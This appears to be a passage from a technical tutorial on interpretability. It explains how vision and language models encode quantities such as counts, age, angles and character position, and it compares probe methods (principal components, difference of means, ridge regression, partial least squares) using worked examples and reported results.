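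One useful assumption concerns how the hidden state changes. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, prove that someone who knows the rule of change can recover the state up to any transformation that gives the same result before the rule as after it. For counts, the rule for "put" is to add 1. Let a(n) be the code for *n* objects, and require that "put" also add 1 to the code:

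a(n + 1) = a(n) + 1, and therefore a(n) = n + a(0)

Only the zero point is undetermined. If "put" must add some constant *c* of unknown size, the code is a(n) = cn + a(0), which is affine and therefore evenly spaced. In the real task, the classifier has to recognise that a step took place, but the steps don't have to be the same length.

Ahuja and colleagues also assume that the encoder loses no information about the picture. This condition would rule out the remainder code, but the real network doesn't meet it, because two numbers can't record where every square is. Their paper contains no experiments. Learning from actions also doesn't always produce a straight line. Goodfire trained a network to predict the next frame after a random acceleration to the left or right, and that network produced the simulated car's bent curve.

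*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary classification recovers the hidden variables behind the data, up to a linear map, under certain assumptions. Each class has a centre on a sphere of hidden variables, its members scatter evenly around that centre, and there are enough centres, sufficiently spread out. If number were one of the hidden variables, it would be recovered in order and evenly spaced. But three action labels hardly supply enough centres, and they describe pairs of pictures instead of single ones. Reizinger and colleagues report linear recovery on simulated data and on a benchmark of images with known generating factors. For photographs, they had to rely on stand-ins for the factors.

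A method without labels gives the clearest contrast between order and spacing. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses training in which a network receives two related views, such as neighbouring video frames, and learns to give them similar embeddings. The training also keeps the overall distribution of embeddings close to a Gaussian, or bell curve, so that they can't all shrink to one point. Suppose the hidden quantity is Gaussian too, and its values in the two views have correlation ρ. A code that is linear in the quantity also has correlation ρ between the views, while a purely quadratic code has ρ² and a purely cubic one ρ³, which for ρ = 0.9 gives 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Any curvature in the code makes the two embeddings less alike, so the best code is linear.

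When there are several hidden quantities, the method recovers them only up to a rotation, so one entry of the embedding may mix several of them and a researcher still has to find the axis. *DSReg* (2026) is an attempt to remove this ambiguity.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian quantities have this guarantee. For other distributions, the most predictable code still always rises or always falls as the quantity increases, but not necessarily in even steps. The same thing happens with a simple count. Suppose a whole number from 0 to 3 goes up by one, goes down by one or stays the same with equal chance, and stays where it is if a move would take it out of range. Among codes with a fixed spread, the one that changes least from one move to the next puts the four numbers at −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92. They are in the right order, but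 the middle gap is 1.4 times as large as the other two.

Klindt and colleagues tested this theory on the two joint angles of a simulated robot arm. When they drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution, forward and reverse R² both reached 0.95. With recorded movements of the arm, reverse R² never exceeded 0.5, but a probe could still read the angles fairly well, with a forward R² of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two joints when the paired frames were eight frames apart. The recorded movements violated several assumptions at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the distribution. A separate experiment provides better evidence, because they varied only the shape of the distribution and found that linear recovery peaked at the Gaussian.

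### Geometry from the statistics of the data

Another group of explanations starts from continuous concepts such as time and colour. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) assumes that each value of the concept has its own direction in the embedding space, and that this direction changes continuously with the value. It also assumes that the cosine between the directions for two nearby values is approximately 1 − kd², where *d* is the distance between the values and *k* is a constant. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, which here is about 2kd². A short step along the curve of embeddings therefore has length of about √(2k) × d, and because these steps add up, length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept.

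This theory predicts the right order and even spacing along a curve. The curve may bend through many dimensions, so the theory doesn't predict a single straight axis. Modell and colleagues tested it on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The rank correlation between the years and their positions along the curve was above 0.99, but the spacing was uneven, with recent years further apart. The spacing fitted the theory well once they measured distance on a logarithmic scale of years before 2019. They chose that scale after plain years had failed, which weakens the test. If researchers may choose the distance measure after seeing the results, the theory predicts order much more firmly than spacing.

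Modell and colleagues assume that similarity reflects distance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why it would. Simple word-embedding models learn the main patterns in a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, compared with chance. Karkada and colleagues found that for pairs of months or years, the entry depends mostly on how far apart the two are. They prove that the main patterns in such a table are waves, so months, which repeat, form a circle, and years form an open curve.

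The details matter for anyone who hopes to read a year from one direction. Let *x* run from −1 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and let co-occurrence fall off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by σ. The direction of greatest variation then follows

sin(k₁x), with k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁)

For σ = 1, k₁ is about 2.03, so the wave peaks at x = 0.77 and then falls. If the period is 1900 to 2000, the peak comes in 1989, and the year 2000 gets the same coordinate as 1977. The coordinate also reverses in the early years, so this direction orders only the middle of the century correctly.

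A linear probe can do better by combining several directions, just as a sum of faster and faster waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues derive a bound on the probe's squared error that, for a one-dimensional quantity, shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of directions. So the full space can contain a straight axis with nearly even spacing even though the embeddings follow a curve. For example, Modell (2026) found in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama-2 lie on a curve through several dimensions, and that a linear probe can read some other functions of the date more precisely than the date itself.

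Karkada and colleagues confirmed the predicted shapes for months, years and US states, both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. When they deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table, the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" occur more often with December than with August, so co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary still reflected the order of the months. A similar mechanism might order other quantities in text, but the researchers didn't test it on numbers of objects, in words or in pictures.

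### Where the order beyond three could come from

None of these accounts covers pictures with more than three objects. The theorems concern inputs like those the network trains on, and pictures that never occur in training have no statistics. The feature extractor is the most likely source of the axis beyond three objects. In their 2021 draft, Kondapaneni and Perona cite earlier studies that found units sensitive to quantity in a network trained only to classify objects, and even in an untrained one. Their own extractor, whose first layers came from AlexNet, may therefore have started with signals that grow with the number of objects. Training would then only have needed to combine these signals so that every square counted about equally, regardless of its size and contrast.

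A sum of contributions from each part of the picture would grow by roughly the same amount with each added square, whether the fourth or the thirtieth. The remainder code would need an extractor that starts again after every third object, which is much harder to build from such signals. This explanation is a conjecture, and at best approximately true, because the network's estimates for 14, 16 and 18 objects were all too low. It is easy to test with a picture of ten squares and two copies of it, one keeping only the five leftmost squares and the other only the five rightmost. If the extractor adds up local contributions, the coordinates of the two copies should sum to that of the original, once the empty picture's coordinate is subtracted from all three.

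## Find the axis

Kondapaneni and Perona found the axis in their "put" and "take" network easily because the embeddings varied almost entirely along one line. Most networks represent many properties at once, so a researcher has to pick one direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The methods below range from one that needs no labels to two that need every input labeled with its amount.

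### Axes without labelled inputs

The *first principal component* is the direction along which the embeddings vary most. Among all vectors *v* of length 1, it maximises

Σ (v·(zᵢ − z̄))²

where z̄ is the average embedding. It is also the direction of the line against which Kondapaneni and Perona measured straightness. Nothing in the formula refers to a quantity. The researcher needs a few labels only to check the order and to decide which end means "more", since *v* and −*v* fit equally well.

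The method suits inputs that differ mainly in the quantity. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave language models short prompts of equations setting each number equal to itself, with the last equation unfinished, as in "95=". They took the embedding at the last equals sign. In five of six models, position along the first principal component matched numerical order with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.97. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.41.

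Embeddings can encode the order even when the score is low like that. Suppose a network's embedding lists a picture's brightness and the number of objects in it, and four pictures have the embeddings (0, 1), (0, 3), (6, 1) and (6, 3). Brightness accounts for 90% of the variance, so the first principal component is (1, 0). The coordinate along this component gives no information about the count, even though the embedding's second entry is the count.

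The same thing happens in real training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but a plot of its embeddings along the first two principal components showed two clusters that reflected only the easy answer. The hard answer appeared in later components. Training the network on the hard answer first narrowed the gap in variance between the two answers but didn't close it. These were yes-or-no properties, but a count that takes several layers to compute could plausibly end up in a minor component too.

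Some models embed text and pictures in the same space. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. With such a model, the researcher can describe the two ends of the range in words, for instance "a photo of a child" and "a photo of an elderly person", and subtract one text embedding from the other:

v = (t_high − t_low) / ‖t_high − t_low‖

The subtraction removes whatever the two descriptions share, including what marks them both as text, which CLIP tends to place in a different region from pictures. The method suits a large unlabelled collection, but choosing the best of many possible prompts still requires some labelled pictures.

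### Two groups from the ends of the range

It is often easy to find a few inputs with very little of a quantity and a few with a lot, even when nobody knows the exact amounts. The researcher averages the embeddings of each group and takes the difference:

v = (μ_high − μ_low) / ‖μ_high − μ_low‖

With one picture in each group, this difference also includes the background, the lighting and everything else that differs between the two pictures. Averaging *n* pictures per group shrinks these accidental differences by a factor of about √n, provided they are unrelated to the quantity.

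*Do vision models know that three is three?* pairs each picture of two objects with a similar picture of three and averages the differences to find the axis. Pairing similar pictures helps check whether the individual differences agree. Sometimes they don't, for example between scattered dots and handwritten digits. The choice of pairs doesn't change the axis, because the average difference is the same for any pairing.

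The difference of means can give an axis that mixes the number of objects with another property, and more pictures can't fix this. Suppose the second entry in the toy network also picks up brightness, so that the four embeddings become (0, 1), (0, 3), (6, 7) and (6, 9). The averages for one and three objects are (3, 4) and (3, 6), which gives the axis (0, 1) and the coordinates 1, 3, 7 and 9. A bright picture of one object now has a higher coordinate than a dim picture of three. Subtracting the first entry from the second would correct this, but the method gives the first entry no weight.

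### Regression on the amounts

*Ridge regression* can make the correction. It is the penalised linear probe that Gurnee and Tegmark used, and it minimises

Σ (qᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

If *Z* is the table of embeddings with the average subtracted, one row per input, the solution is

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀ(q − q̄)

The inverse matrix accounts for which entries vary together. In the toy example, with λ close to zero, *w* is (−1, 1), so the regression subtracts brightness and recovers the counts exactly. With λ = 4, the coordinate is proportional to the count plus a tenth of the brightness, which still sorts the pictures correctly. Above λ = 18, the correction is too weak, and the bright picture of one object again has a higher coordinate than the dim picture of three. The researcher has to choose λ using inputs left out of the fit.

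Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted a ridge regression at every layer of three language models as the models read addition problems. The regression predicted the logarithms of the numbers, which had two to ten digits. R² on new problems was high at every layer. But the dataset had equally many numbers of each length, and if the numbers were spread evenly within each length, digit count alone would account for about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. A stricter score, the share of predictions within 1% of the true number, stayed below 50% at every layer and showed the differences between layers more clearly. In Llama-2-7B, the first layer's predictions fell into bands according to the number's length, layer 10's were close to the true values, and layer 30's were noisier again.

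*Partial least squares* uses the same labels differently. Its first axis is the direction whose coordinate has the greatest covariance with the quantity:

v ∝ Σ (qᵢ − q̄)(zᵢ − z̄)

The first axis of partial least squares is the direction that ridge regression approaches as λ becomes very large. With only two label values, it is the direction of the difference between the two group means. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) describe a similar link for classifiers in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, where probe directions roughly follow the difference between one class's average and the average of the rest. Partial least squares is useful when labels are few and the embedding's entries are strongly correlated, because it doesn't have to invert a large matrix. To correct for something like brightness, it has to remove what the first axis explains and fit more axes.

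AlQuabeh and colleagues used both methods on their numbers and, as a control, on random strings of letters, which they treated as numbers in base 26. The table gives rank correlations.

| Model | Numbers, first principal component | Numbers, partial least squares | Letters, partial least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
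| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The method without labels ordered the numbers better in four of the six models. A likely reason is that the labels were raw numbers clustered around powers of ten, so the largest ones dominated the sum in the formula. Taking logarithms of the labels first, as Zhu and colleagues did, would avoid this. AlQuabeh and colleagues add that partial least squares distorts the spacing between numbers by pulling the axis towards its labels.

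The letter strings give a reason for caution about the partial least squares result in Llama-3.1-8B. The method seems to find an order among the numbers that the principal component missed, but it ordered meaningless strings just as well. Longer strings have larger values in base 26, so an axis that tracked only length would put them in order, and it could order numbers the same way.

### Seven encoders and nine datasets

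Sonthalia and colleagues ran the broadest test of such axes in vision. They used seven image encoders, networks that turn pictures into embeddings. Three were CLIP models, and the other four, including Meta's DINOv2, were trained on images without captions. Nine datasets covered age, crowd size, three angles of head rotation, aesthetic ratings and the decade in which a photograph was taken. For each combination of encoder and dataset, they fitted a linear regression to training pictures and measured rank correlation on separate test pictures.

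They compared each result with three others. Fitting the same regression to an encoder with random weights shows how much order is present without training. A small nonlinear network fitted to the frozen embeddings estimates how much order they contain in any form. Fine-tuning the whole encoder shows how well the architecture can learn the quantity. The table gives averages over the seven encoders, sorted by how well the linear axis did.

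| Quantity (dataset) | Linear axis | Untrained | Nonlinear | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.869 | 0.135 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.861 | 0.266 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Head pitch (Kinect) | 0.803 | 0.405 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.766 | 0.199 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| Aesthetics (KonIQ-10k) | 0.761 | 0.435 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
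| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-A) | 0.734 | 0.120 | 0.749 | 0.689 |
| Decade (Historical Color Images) | 0.680 | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.722 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.653 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Head yaw (Kinect) | 0.434 | 0.078 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head roll (Kinect) | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.326 | 0.859 |

For age and crowd size, a single direction does nearly as well as the nonlinear network and far better than the untrained encoders. The untrained encoders already score above 0.4 on pitch and KonIQ-10k, so training contributes less to the linear results there than the scores alone suggest. On both ShanghaiTech datasets, which have at most 400 training pictures, fine-tuning did worse than the frozen embeddings, even though Sonthalia and colleagues call the fine-tuned score an upper bound.

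Yaw (turning the head left or right) and roll (tilting it sideways) are the clear failures. Fine-tuned encoders predict both angles well, so the pictures contain the information. The nonlinear network's lead on yaw suggests that this angle may need more than one direction. Scores here also vary widely between encoders, from 0.804 for DINOv2 to 0.120 for one CLIP model. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that an attribute is easier to rank when it varies more in the encoder's training data, but they didn't test this.

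Again, the axis ranked pictures well but estimated amounts poorly. On UCF-QNRF, where pictures show between 49 and 12,865 people, the axis from the largest CLIP model had a rank correlation of 0.86, but its estimates were off by 246 people on average, compared with 80 for a specialised crowd counter.

Finding an axis often took few labels. On Adience, about 1,000 of the 11,000 training pictures were enough to close 95% of the gap between the untrained score and the full regression's score. One picture from each end of the age range gave an average rank correlation of about 0.75, while regression on the same number of labelled pictures gave a correlation near zero. A lightly penalised regression on two pictures also amounts to drawing a line between them, so the advantage must come mostly from choosing pictures far apart in age. Up to about 1,000 pictures, comparing groups from the two ends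 of the age range worked at least as well as using exact labels.

Text prompts did worse than regression. Averaged over the three CLIP models, the best difference between two prompts reached 0.782 on Adience, compared with 0.917 for regression, and 0.449 on the decade of a photograph, compared with 0.790. For crowd size, a single prompt beat the difference on all three datasets. The gap between text and supervision is much smaller in newer models. *Zero-Shot Rankability* tested multimodal language models, which can embed a picture together with an instruction about what to look for. In these models, axes from text reached 90% of the performance of supervised ones, compared with 61% in models like CLIP.

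### Moving an axis to another dataset

Sonthalia and colleagues also fitted an axis on one dataset and used it to rank the pictures in another. The last column of the table gives the cosine between the two datasets' axes.

| Datasets | First axis on second dataset | Second axis on first dataset | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience, UTKFace (age) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| UCF-QNRF, ShanghaiTech-A (crowds) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
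| UCF-QNRF, ShanghaiTech-B (crowds) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| ShanghaiTech-A, ShanghaiTech-B (crowds) | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| AVA, KonIQ-10k (aesthetics) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

A cosine of 0.36 means the two age axes are 69° apart, yet each orders the other's faces fairly well. This is possible because two axes can differ mainly in directions along which the pictures' embeddings hardly vary. For example, suppose the axes are (1, 0) and (0.36, 0.93), and the first entry of the embedding has ten times the standard deviation of the second and varies independently of it. The coordinates along the two axes then have a correlation of 0.97. The cosine between two axes is therefore a poor guide to whether they give the same readings.

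The transfer scores also need a baseline, which axes for unrelated quantities can provide. The axis for AVA's aesthetic ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with crowd size in ShanghaiTech-B, and the UCF-QNRF crowd axis had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the age of the faces in Adience. Compared with these, the transfer scores for age and most crowd axes are convincing, but the scores of 0.45 and 0.28 for aesthetics are not.

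### When a regression fits perfectly at every layer

Using separate test pictures protected these results from overfitting, which happens easily when a quantity takes few distinct values. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, averaged language-model embeddings for each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, then fitted a ridge regression from the 4,096 entries of each average to the logarithm of the number. R² was 1.0 at every layer, so it could not be used to choose a layer. A regression with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit 26 examples exactly for practically any embeddings and any labels.

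A smaller case, with one embedding for each count from one to five, shows how to detect this. In one network, the embeddings lie in a row, one unit apart. In another, they are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, so every pair is equally far apart and the counts have no order. If several sets of weights fit exactly, the regression uses the smallest set.

| R² of the regression | In a row | Equally far apart |
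|---|---|---|
| On the training labels, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| On the training labels, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| On each count when left out of training | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| On shuffled training labels, on average | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The first row doesn't distinguish the two networks, but the others do. Leaving out a count is the most direct test. In the unordered network, the entry for the missing count was zero in every training example, so the regression gives it no weight and predicts the average of the other four counts. That is 3.5 for one object and 2.5 for five, which reverses their order. The researcher has to split the data by value. If each count had twenty slightly different pictures and the researcher divided them at random, every count would appear on both sides, and the unordered network would pass because the regression would already have been fitted to pictures from every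 cluster.

The penalty lowers R² more for the unordered network because that network needs a separate weight for every count, while the row needs only one weight. But with λ = 0.1, the unordered network's R² would still be 0.99. Cacioli's regression also had a penalty.

Shuffling the labels shows how much of a score the fitting procedure can produce by itself. The version in the table shuffles labels among whole counts and scores the fit on the same data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common version for held-out data, which shuffles only the training labels. If the real result depended on a link between embeddings and labels, the score should then fall to chance.

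Choosing the layer with the best score raises a probe's score even when the labels are shuffled. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for correctness in medical question answering and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77. Shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers, but 0.557 when only each model's best layer was counted, and reached 0.622 in the most extreme case. A best-layer score should therefore be compared with the best-layer score for shuffled labels. Scores on the training data don't help in choosing a layer, because a linear classifier can often separate the training examples perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) found this in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

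As a check that doesn't depend on the regression, Cacioli required the first principal component of the 26 averages to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm of the number. An axis found by two such different methods is unlikely to be an accident of fitting.

### Choosing a method, a layer and a sample size

1. Set aside some whole values before fitting anything, for example every picture with 4, 9 or 15 objects. Values inside the range test interpolation, and values beyond its ends test extrapolation. Keep all pictures of one person or one video on the same side of the split.
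2. Match the method to the labels. Without any, try several principal components and, in a model that accepts text, prompts. With a few examples, use groups from the two extremes. Once there are more than about a thousand labelled inputs, ridge regression is the default, with partial least squares as a comparison.
3. Choose the layer and λ together, using a second set of left-out values, and report the scores for all layers. Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and with an untrained network. In a language model, the position in the text and the wording of the prompt belong to this search too. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) found that replacing a prompt that described the rating scale with a bare question substantially lowered rank correlation in the deep layers.
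4. Double the number of labelled inputs until the score on left-out values stops rising. About 1,000 pictures were enough for age on Adience, but aesthetic ratings on AVA took 8,000 to 16,000. More pictures of the same five counts don't make up for having only five counts.
5. Score the chosen axis once on the values set aside at the start.

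## Check whether the quantity lies on a line, a curve or a circle

If an axis correctly orders held-out inputs, a linear probe can read the quantity from their embeddings. But the embeddings may still lie on a curve that rises along the probe's direction. This matters when you measure distances, extend the axis beyond the fitted range or edit an embedding to represent another amount.

### How half a circle can pass for a line

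Suppose a toy network places the amounts 0 to 10 at equal steps around half a circle, so that amount *q* has the embedding (−cos 18°q, sin 18°q). The second entry is the same for 2 and 8, for 3 and 7, and so on, so the best linear probe gives it no weight. That probe multiplies the first entry by 4.24 and adds 5.

| Amount | Embedding | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1.00, 0.00) | 0.76 | +0.76 |
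| 1 | (−0.95, 0.31) | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 2 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 1.57 | −0.43 |
| 3 | (−0.59, 0.81) | 2.51 | −0.49 |
| 4 | (−0.31, 0.95) | 3.69 | −0.31 |
| 5 | (0.00, 1.00) | 5.00 | 0.00 |

From 6 to 10, the same errors repeat in reverse order with opposite signs. The rank correlation is 1 and forward R² is 0.98, so most researchers would accept the axis as straight. But the estimate rises by only 0.21 between 0 and 1, compared with 1.31 between 4 and 5, although the steps along the curve are all equal. The rank-1 residual that Kondapaneni and Perona used is 43%, which would reveal the bend, and reverse R² is 0.80, lower than forward R². If the arc covered three quarters of a circle, the coordinate would turn back near both ends and the estimates would no longer be in the right order.

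Kutluozen and colleagues add that the part of the curve outside the probe's direction can affect how well a network handles unfamiliar inputs. The probe's score gives no information about that part.

### An angle needs two directions

Some quantities can't lie in order on any single axis, because they return to where they started. A camera that circles an object once ends with the picture it began with, so the embedding and its coordinate *s* must also return to their starting values. If *s* rose all the way round, it would have to drop back suddenly at the end.

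Allowing the coordinate to rise and fall doesn't solve the problem. For each direction α, compare its coordinate with that of the opposite direction:

D(α) = s(α) − s(α + 180°)

After half a turn, D has the same size but the opposite sign. If the coordinate changes continuously, D must pass through zero along the way, and at that point two opposite directions have the same reading on the axis.

The researcher can read the angle α from just two axes by fitting one linear probe to cos α and another to sin α, then taking the angle of the point formed by the two estimates. Estimates of −0.5 and 0.87, for example, give 120°. Both probes are needed because 120° and 240° have the same cosine. For small datasets, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a version that first reduces the embeddings to five principal components.

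Fitting one probe to the angle in degrees would understate what the embeddings contain. If they form a perfect circle and the angles are spread evenly from 0° to 360°, the best probe has an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61. The fit is poor because 359° and 1° are next to each other on the circle but at opposite ends of the label range.

The researcher also has to find the right period. Months repeat every 12, but to work out which month comes four months after June, the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 4 much as it adds other numbers. The sum appears on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* has the position

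(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

so the circle with period 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same point. A quantity that never repeats can therefore still have a circular code.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the model to move its embeddings towards ideal circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy on the month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% they got by training on the answers. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy by just one percentage point, so the training must have improved something besides the circles.

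### Viewing direction in eight vision models

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) looked for a cosine and sine pair in eight pretrained vision models, four of them image generators. Each rendered scene shows a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves, the renderer adjusts its aim and zoom to keep both spheres' centres at the same two pixels, so a probe can't use their positions in the image. The spheres' apparent size, shading and shadows still change.

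Ding took the difference between the embeddings at the two spheres, subtracted its average over the camera's path, and predicted the result from the viewing direction:

h(α) ≈ w₁ cos α + w₂ sin α

The vectors w₁ and w₂, which define a plane, had to be the same for every scene. The score is the share of the embeddings' variance that this formula explains in new scenes.

A separate test used ordinary linear probes to read the direction from a single image. Ding fitted the probes to views from circular camera paths and tested them on elliptical paths, which partly left the region the training cameras had covered. For comparison, a small neural network received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. Errors are in degrees, and random guessing would give 90°.

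| Model | Variance in the shared plane | Error inside the region | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| PixArt-α | 0.71 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.68 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| CLIP | 0.54 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| MAE | 0.53 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| SigLIP | 0.41 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Measurements only | – | 2.4 | 63.4 |

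Inside the region, the measurements work as well as the models' embeddings, so accuracy there is weak evidence about what the models represent. Outside it, seven of the eight models remain accurate while the measurements fail. The probes weren't trained on views from outside the region, though the models may have been trained on similar ones. Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but the largest error outside the region. Its plane and its probe come from different layers, and across the eight models, those with stronger planes don't tend to have more accurate probes.

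The same plane worked for all the scenes with spheres. This is a stronger finding than a plane within one scene, which would be unremarkable because anything that varies smoothly with an angle and repeats usually has some cosine and sine component. With scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own plane in every model.

Ding also tried to turn the camera in PixArt-α, which generates pictures from text. At each generation step, Ding moved the spheres' embeddings to the position in the plane for a view 90° or 180° away. In the eight pictures that the model could reproduce faithfully without the edit, this changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture, but turned the view by at most 7°.

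The plane does carry information to later layers. Removing it raised the error of a probe in the next layer from 7° to 37°. According to Ding, the edit failed because it acts only at the spheres, while the viewpoint of the finished picture depends on evidence spread across the floor, shadows and background.

### Units that prefer a particular number

Curves can also come from how individual units respond, where a unit is one entry of an embedding or one neuron in a brain. A *monotonic* unit responds more strongly, or more weakly, as the number of objects grows. A *tuned* unit responds most to one particular number and less to numbers on either side.

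A linear probe can read both. Suppose each tuned unit gives 1 for its preferred number, 0.5 for the numbers next to it and 0 for all others. Weighting each response by half the unit's preferred number and adding the results recovers the amount exactly. For 4, the sum is 0.5×1.5 + 1×2 + 0.5×2.5 = 4. But the embeddings don't form a straight line. The distances from 4 to 5, 6, 7 and 8 are 1, 1.58, 1.73 and 1.73. Equal steps along a line would give 1, 2, 3 and 4. The distance between embeddings stays at 1.73 for any two numbers three or more steps apart.

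Monkeys have both kinds of unit. Several studies had already found neurons tuned to particular numbers. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) reports recordings from 57 neurons in a part of the brain that helps control eye movements. The monkeys saw 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots and only had to move their eyes to a target elsewhere. Firing rose with the number of dots in 14 neurons and fell in 17. The effect remained after controlling for dot size, density and colour. Roitman and colleagues suggest that these neurons add up the objects and pass the total to tuned neurons, as in some earlier computer models of number.

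Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, found a different result in an artificial network. They trained it to name objects in photographs, then showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. In its final layer, 9.6% of units were tuned to a number and only 0.5% were monotonic. A small classifier given the tuned units' responses was 81% accurate at judging whether two pictures had the same number of dots. Removing the monotonic units from the last three layers lowered its accuracy only to 77%, so tuned units don't always depend on monotonic ones. However, about a third of the tuned units preferred 1 or 30, the ends of the tested range, where a peak can look the same as a steady rise or fall.

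The balance differs in other systems. Shangguan and colleagues found that, in the recurrent layers of the ball-counting robot, activity rose with number in 28.1% of units and fell in 27.3%. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) reports mostly monotonic units in networks that learn to generate pictures. *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* found evidence of tuning in people. After adapting to 50 dots, people underestimated smaller numbers and overestimated larger ones. Opposing monotonic channels should have shifted all estimates in the same direction.

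Some of this variation may come from how researchers choose which units to report. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined 17 language models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with a number's size, the top neurons were all monotonic, because a neuron whose activation peaks in the middle of the range (a tuned neuron) has a low linear correlation. When they fitted a curve instead, they found hundreds to thousands of tuned neurons in every model. Tuned neurons were common among the 30 best-fitting neurons in some model families, such as Llama and Mistral, but rare or absent among them in Qwen models.

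### How a language model tracks its position in a line

Lines in emails, source code and many other texts break at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model has to track how many characters are in the current line and compare that count with the width of earlier lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

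A linear probe near the start of the network predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, yet the average embeddings for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. Editing only those six dimensions to match the average for a different count was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. The researchers also split the embeddings into many separate signals and found ten that respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows.

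One reason a single axis wouldn't work, according to Gurnee and colleagues, is that the model has to tell 41 characters from 42. Spacing 150 positions widely enough along one line would require some very large numbers, which networks of this kind handle badly. A curve can keep neighbouring positions apart without going far from the origin.

The other reason is that language models compare positions in a text by multiplying vectors. If the count *i* and the line width *k* were single coordinates, their product would grow with both, with no peak where they match. On a circle, the product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they point the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates one curve relative to the other so that the product peaks when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end of the line is near.

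Todd and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its character-count embeddings closer to an ideal helix. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training on the line breaks themselves brought it down to 4.6.

### Space and time in Llama 2

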